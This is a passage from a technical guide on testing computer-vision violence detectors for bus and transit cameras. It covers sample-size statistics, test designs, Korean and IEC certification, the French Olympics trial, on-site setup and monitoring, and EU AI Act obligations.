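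A good detector can easily fail such a short test. One with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 clips (0.98⁵⁹). A longer test that allows a few misses passes more good detectors without passing more bad ones.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires far more video, though this video is easy to collect. On a bus in service for 16 hours a day, a 5% false-alarm rate on two-second clips would mean 1,440 false alarms a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a day, the developer needs about three days of service without a false alarm. The test should cover more days and several buses, because false alarms tend to come in bursts.

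Testing every combination of four conditions at three levels is expensive:

combinations = 3⁴ = 81

violent clips = 81 × 59 = 4,779

A pairwise design uses fewer combinations but still includes every pair of levels from any two conditions. For the bus levels chosen earlier, nine combinations are enough:

| Combination | Viewpoint | Light | Distance | People in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Front corner | Daylight | 3 m | 2 |
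| 2 | Front corner | Cabin lights | 6 m | 10 |
| 3 | Front corner | Near-infrared | 9 m | 30 |
| 4 | Rear corner | Daylight | 6 m | 30 |
| 5 | Rear corner | Cabin lights | 9 m | 2 |
| 6 | Rear corner | Near-infrared | 3 m | 10 |
| 7 | Overhead | Daylight | 9 m | 10 |
| 8 | Overhead | Cabin lights | 3 m | 30 |
| 9 | Overhead | Near-infrared | 6 m | 2 |

This design needs 9 × 59 = 531 violent clips. But it covers only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three conditions, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide. For example, it leaves out an overhead camera under near-infrared light with 30 people in view. If the developer suspects that this combination causes failures, testing it requires another 59 clips.

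The developer also can't identify the cause of a failure from this design alone. If the detector fails combination 9, the cause could be the viewpoint, the light, the distance or an interaction between them. The developer can find out by starting from combination 9 and changing one condition at a time.

Testing several combinations also makes a bad detector more likely to pass at least one by luck. If the true miss rate were 5% in all nine combinations, the chance of at least one perfect result would be about 36%. The developer would need 102 clips per combination, or 918 in total, to have 95% confidence in all nine results together.

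Combining staged and altered video can reduce the number of performances. Three cameras recording at once capture all three viewpoints. If the fight is about 3 m from each camera and the network's input is 224 pixels wide, shrinking the frames to a width of 112 or 75 pixels and enlarging them again imitates the loss of detail at 6 m and 9 m. The actors then need to repeat the fight only for the nine combinations of light and crowd size. At 59 performances each, that takes 531 performances and produces clips for all 81 combinations. People stay the same size in the altered frames, however, so some real recordings at 6 m and 9 m are still necessary.

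All these calculations assume independent clips. Clips with the same actors count for less because the people move, dress and fight in similar ways. If a detector misses one of an actor's punches, it is more likely to miss the next. Survey statisticians estimate the effect with this formula:

effective number of clips = number of clips ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of clips from each pair of actors, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose six pairs of actors each provide ten clips and ρ is 0.3. The 60 clips are then equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and a detector that misses none of them can be said only to have a miss rate below about 17%. If ρ were 1, the clips would be equivalent to six independent ones, and the limit would rise to 39%.

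Clips cut from one fight, or views of the same punch, are even more alike. A better plan is to recruit 59 pairs of people and have each pair stage one fight in each of the nine combinations of light and crowd size, so that every combination is tested on 59 different pairs. If all the fights take place on one bus, however, they share its seats, windows and camera mounts, so even a perfect result is weak evidence that the detector would work on another model of bus.

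## Certification, site tests and legal requirements

Few buyers can stage hundreds of fights, so many will look for a certificate from an official test. A certificate helps rule out weak products, but the test footage comes from other cameras in other places, so the buyer still has to test the detector on site.

### South Korea's certification

The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a government agency, certifies software that detects specific events on video. Its test categories include fighting, loitering, intrusion, abandoned objects, falls and arson, according to Venture Square's *Sage 'Safety', Korea Internet & Security Agency Certification Acquired*. The same six events appear in Smart City Korea's *AI based Selective Monitoring System* (2023), a government description of software for city control rooms. A later Smart City Korea page (2024) presents KISA certification as the sign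 that a control room's algorithms are "verified".

*AI-Based Intelligent CCTV Detection Performance Improvement* (Ryu and Kim, 2023) describes test videos that last up to ten minutes and have a resolution of at least 1280 by 730 pixels, probably a misprint for 1280 by 720. The footage for private-sector uses covers clear weather, rain, snow and fog, and six times of day, including sunrise, sunset and night. In principle, three cameras film each event from close, medium and long distances. About 140 companies held a certificate by October 2023.

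Ryu and Kim don't say whether the number of people in view varies, although they list occlusion among the main causes of errors. They also don't say whether the fight videos include infrared footage. The fire category uses both colour and infrared footage, according to Venture Square's *Seelab Receives KISA Intelligent CCTV Performance Test Certification*.

LG Uplus' *LG유플러스, U+지능형CCTV, 침입·배회·방화 분야 KISA 인증 완료* (2020) explains that an alarm counts as correct if it comes between two seconds before the event and ten seconds after it. An alarm can therefore pass even if a short fight has already ended. The pass mark was 90% in 2020 and still 90% in 2025, when The Asia Business Daily published *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing*.

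A single pass mark can hide poor performance in some conditions because it applies to an average. If the score is the share of fights detected and the videos are split equally among the six times of day, a detector that catches 98% of fights at five of those times but only 50% at night still passes with 90%. With only 60 fight videos, a score of 90% would also be compatible with a true miss rate from 5% to 20%.

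Short videos are even less useful for measuring false alarms. Sixty ten-minute videos add up to ten hours, so a detector that raises one false alarm per ten hours of video would raise about one in the test. On a bus with six cameras running 16 hours a day, the same rate would produce an average of 9.6 false alarms a day, or 4,800 a day across a fleet of 500 such buses.

A buyer can ask the developer for the KISA results broken down by time of day and camera distance. LG Uplus announced only that its product had scored above 90 in three categories, none of them fighting, so a buyer should also check which category a certificate covers.

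### The international standard and i-LIDS

The IEC published IEC 62676-6, a standard for testing video analysis software, on 18 February 2026. It belongs to the same series as the pixel-density guidance. The European standards body CENELEC approved the text without changes the following month, and its members have until 30 April 2027 to adopt it nationally.

The standard sets out test criteria for ten functions:

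- moving objects
- unattended objects
- removed objects
- line crossing
- intrusion
- movement in the wrong direction
- loitering
- counting
- crowd density
- object classification

Fighting is not one of the ten, nor is it among the more complex scenarios that the scope of the IEC standard gives as examples, such as a person down, tailgating, a fire or an attack with a vehicle. A test laboratory could still apply the general method to violence by running the software on footage and comparing the alarms with a record of what happened, but it would have to supply its own fight videos. The IEC leaves certification to independent bodies.

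The table compares the conditions varied in the Korean footage with the difficulty levels in the international standard. In the standard, a "sterile" scene is one that should normally be empty.

| Condition | KISA test footage | IEC 62676-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Three cameras, chosen by distance | Camera shake, but no separate level for mounting position |
| Light | Six times of day, several kinds of weather | Night, poor light, strong shadows |
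| Resolution | Near, medium and far cameras | No separate level |
| People in view | No variation reported | Sterile and non-sterile scenes, partly hidden targets |

Neither scheme has a level for overhead or fisheye views, so a pass is little evidence of how well a system will work with a camera on the ceiling of a bus.

The 2024 final draft of the IEC standard takes some of its examples from i-LIDS (Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems), a test library that Britain's Home Office created in the 2000s. These scenarios include parked vehicles, people entering a sterile zone and following someone across several cameras. The tracking scenario changes the viewpoint, and another scenario uses infrared. The draft has no separate scenario for resolution or crowd size. None of these scenarios involves violence, so an old i-LIDS rating is not evidence that a product can detect fights.

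### Laboratory tests before purchase

Before the 2024 trial, the French government had its national testing laboratory, LNE, compare five products. The laboratory ran two rounds of tests on footage that the interior ministry had made for the purpose. According to the Comité d'évaluation, technical quality counted for 60% of the final mark and price for 40%. Measured detection performance made up 36.67% of the technical mark:

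0.6 × 36.67% = 22%

Price counted almost twice as much as detection performance. The Comité d'évaluation found that the software performed differently in service than in the laboratory, partly because people appeared at different sizes on the users' cameras than in the training footage. The software also did better in enclosed spaces, such as station corridors, than in open ones.

An official test can also leave out a type of event that matters later. The Comité d'évaluation cites Evolv, a US maker of weapon scanners. Its equipment did well in official evaluations, but later tests showed that it could not detect knives. Similarly, a violence detector that passes a test on brawls may miss one seated passenger robbing another.

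### Setting up each camera

In France, installers set up the software one camera at a time. They chose which events to detect, because not every event is relevant in every place. They then marked the zones of the picture to monitor for each event and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre.

Badly drawn zones caused many false alerts. At SNCF, the software flagged passengers getting on and off trains as intruders because their bodies overlapped the track zone. At the Olympic rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, it flagged animals, insects and branches moving in the wind as intruders.

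If people at the end of a platform cover too few pixels for a violence detector to recognise a punch, the installer should end the detection zone before that point, and the operator should record the area beyond it as unmonitored. On a bus, excluding the windows keeps out passing traffic but could also hide a blow to the face, because the head and shoulders of a passenger in a window seat often appear in front of the glass. The installer should therefore test the detector with and without the windows and compare missed fights as well as false alarms.

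The installer also needs to decide when the detector runs. The Comité d'évaluation suggests switching alerts off when no one can respond, such as at night in places without patrols. It regrets that control-room staff could not themselves pause individual cameras, for example while cleaners worked in a monitored area.

A useful alert screen would show which part of the picture triggered the alarm, but the French systems could do this only during setup. RATP wanted the marking in service too, to help staff understand mistakes. SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole picture without being influenced by the software. A compromise would be to leave the marking out of the live view and show it afterwards, when someone reviews the false alarms.

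### Silent running

After setting up the cameras, the installer runs the software on live video without sending alerts to the control room. This shows how many false alarms the settings produce before control room staff have to deal with them.

SNCF told Dumont and de La Gontrie that setting up the software at a site should take several days or even weeks. During that time, the software needs to be exposed to changes in crowd size, light and weather, as well as animals, different kinds of equipment, and staff doing repairs or cleaning. SNCF first allowed almost two weeks for setup before events of one to three days, and less at stations where it had already done this. The Paris police initially used the software at events lasting less than three days. Cannes had four days for setup before its film festival.

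A short trial can easily miss a common condition. If it rains heavily on one day in five, and each day's weather is independent, the chance of having no heavy rain is

over 3 days: 0.8³ = 51%

over 14 days: 0.8¹⁴ = 4%

Wet days tend to cluster, so the real chance of missing them is higher. This happened before the Paris Olympics, when setup took place in fine weather.

For a bus, silent running should cover at least a full week of normal service, including the school run, rush hours and late weekend nights. The route should include any tunnels. If the week is dry, the operator needs to extend the silent running or repeat it later.

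French rules made setup harder because an official from the interior ministry had to supervise it. Cannes said the official's presence added nothing and left much less time for the work. SNCF wanted to take charge of setup, arguing that it has no effect on the public because no alerts reach the control-room operators. But the software still analyses everyone in view, so the transport company should tell passengers about it even at this stage. The French users did so with posters.

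SNCF's data show that adjusting the settings reduced both the number of alerts and the share that were false. As at Cannes, a higher threshold could produce the same reductions while causing the system to miss more real events. Silent running is unlikely to reveal this, because a few weeks of video from most cameras will contain no fights.

### Staged incidents

SNCF had planned to measure the share of real events that the software detected, but never did. This would have required staged incidents or a comparison with real ones, and the trial's conditions and timetable allowed neither.

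Testing each camera as thoroughly as a new detector is unrealistic. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 staged fights per camera. RATP and SNCF each used up to 300 cameras, and an operator with 300 would need 17,700 fights. A practical alternative is to measure the miss rate on a sample of cameras and briefly check every camera for gross faults, such as a misplaced zone or a blocked view.

Suppose actors stage three fights in front of each camera, and a camera fails if the software misses at least two. If results are independent, the chance of failure is

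3m²(1 − m) + m³

where m is the camera's miss rate.

| Camera's true miss rate | Chance that it fails the check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% |

Testing 300 cameras this way takes 900 staged fights, and about eight working cameras would fail by chance and need a second test. The check finds most badly faulty cameras, but only half of those that miss 50% of fights.

The actors should stage fights where detection is hardest, such as the far end of the camera's zone, and repeat some of them at night under normal cabin lighting. A closed station or a depot is safer for these tests, but it has no crowd, so the operator also needs volunteers to fill the aisle. The operator could use KISA's ten seconds as the maximum alarm delay.

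### Checks after launch

The French software did not learn while in use, so it behaved the same way until someone updated it. However, the Comité d'évaluation reports that knocks, vandalism and maintenance work could move a camera, so that its zones no longer matched the scene. The software then produced many false alerts and misses, and staff had to set it up again.

Even a small knock matters. If a camera turns sideways by 5 degrees, a zone 10 m away shifts by

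10 × tan(5°) ≈ 0.9 m

If a camera moves, the system can wrongly register someone standing safely on a platform as being inside the track zone. Software can detect the movement by comparing fixed objects, such as doors and poles, with a reference picture taken when the operator accepted the camera.

A covered or broken camera is easier to notice than a dirty one because the picture turns black, freezes or loses nearly all its detail. Dirt reduces contrast and fine detail gradually. To detect it, the software should compare each picture with earlier ones from the same time of day, since every camera loses detail at night. The IEC standard includes tests of whether a system detects abnormal video and its own faults, so a buyer can ask for those results.

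A single faulty camera can distort the figures for a whole site. In SNCF's April 2024 data, a vandalised camera skewed the alert counts so much that they had to be corrected to allow a fair comparison over time.

The operator should also track the detector's scores, including those below the alarm threshold. In the earlier invented example, a bus produces 28,800 clips a day, non-violent scores centre on 0, violent scores centre on 2.5, and the threshold is 2.68. If a dirty lens lowered every score by 0.5, non-violent scores would centre on −0.5 and violent scores on 2.0.

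| | Clean lens | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 107 | 21 |
| Violent clips missed | 57% | 75% |

Staff would probably welcome the fall in false alarms, although the detector now misses more violence. The problem would show up in the average score within a day, because a shift of 0.5 is very large for an average over thousands of clips. Comparing the scores with those from the same route and time of day would help distinguish a dirty lens from an unusually quiet day.

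Tracking the detector's scores cannot reveal every fault. For example, if new, higher seat backs lower the scores only for violent clips, the operator has to stage more fights to discover the problem.

Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | Test needed |
|---|---|
| New software version | Run the stored acceptance clips through both versions, then a few days of silent running |
| New compression or exposure settings | New recordings, because the stored clips have the old settings |
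| New lens or camera position | New zones and staged fights on that camera |
| New vehicle model | Full setup, silent running and staged fights |

The operator should compare two software versions clip by clip, because better results by day can offset worse results at night in the totals. The operator should not give the developer the stored clips for training.

The French trial shows why operators need to record which software version they are running. The suppliers improved their software after users reported problems, but because of tight deadlines, only some of the updates were in place for the Olympics.

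### What French law required

The 2023 law that authorised the French trial required a test phase in conditions similar to actual use, confirmed by a validation report. The data for training, validation and testing had to be relevant, adequate and representative. The software had to log its alerts automatically, allow human control and have a way to stop it at any time. Outside suppliers had to provide full technical documentation and help correct errors.

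These provisions, as Dumont and de La Gontrie quote them, set no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate and don't define "similar" conditions. A laboratory test on specially made footage could formally meet the requirement even if the cameras were at different heights or the light was better than in actual use. A stricter rule would name the conditions to test and require a separate miss rate for each.

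The law also made representative data harder to obtain. According to the Comité d'évaluation, footage from the trial could have improved the software, but the law did not allow anyone to collect it for training. This protected the people on camera but left developers without examples from the stations where their software would run. Recording consenting actors and volunteers would avoid most of this conflict.

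### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places most of its testing duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses does not name violence detection, so a detector that only alerts staff to a possible fight, without identifying anyone, will usually fall outside the list. Adding other functions can bring the detector within it.

| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Alerting staff to a possible fight | Usually not high-risk |
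| Identifying the attacker from a distance by face | High-risk, and largely banned for live police use in public places |
| Inferring anger or intentions from a face or body | High-risk, and banned at work and in schools except for medical or safety reasons |
| Monitoring and evaluating how drivers or other staff behave | High-risk |
| Helping police assess who may commit a crime | High-risk, and banned if based only on profiling or personality traits |

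Whether a system infers emotions or intentions may cause the most dispute. While a system that reports a punch only has to detect a visible movement, one that warns of an attack before it starts may have to infer what someone intends. That could count as emotion recognition under the Act if the system relies on biometric data, such as measurements of a person's face or gait. Police in Antwerp have announced cameras meant to recognise violent behaviour and alert officers, according to the Comité d'évaluation. Their status under the Act would depend on what the system infers.

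The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the French trial software was probably not high-risk, because it seemed intended to improve the result of an earlier human activity. This reasoning is questionable because the software often flags scenes that nobody has watched yet. The conclusion also does not necessarily apply to violence detection, since the trial software did not analyse behaviour or emotions.

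The Act requires training and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must reflect the place and circumstances of intended use, to the extent that use requires. A developer selling a high-risk detector for night buses could not easily justify using only daytime street footage.

The developer must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The system must be appropriately accurate, perform consistently throughout its life and handle errors and faults as well as possible. The Act sets no numerical values for these requirements. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, which would include darkness or crowding if tests show that they reduce accuracy. Operators must monitor the system in use and, where they control the video it receives, make sure that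 the video suits the system's intended purpose.

The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act leaves most of the detail on AI that serves as a safety component of a motor vehicle or train to separate vehicle legislation.

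Vehicle-safety rules do not appear to include a test for detecting violence between passengers. EU rules for new vehicles require warnings for drowsy and distracted drivers. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also assesses seat-belt reminders and the detection of children left inside. A car with a top safety rating may therefore have a cabin camera that no one has tested for detecting violence.
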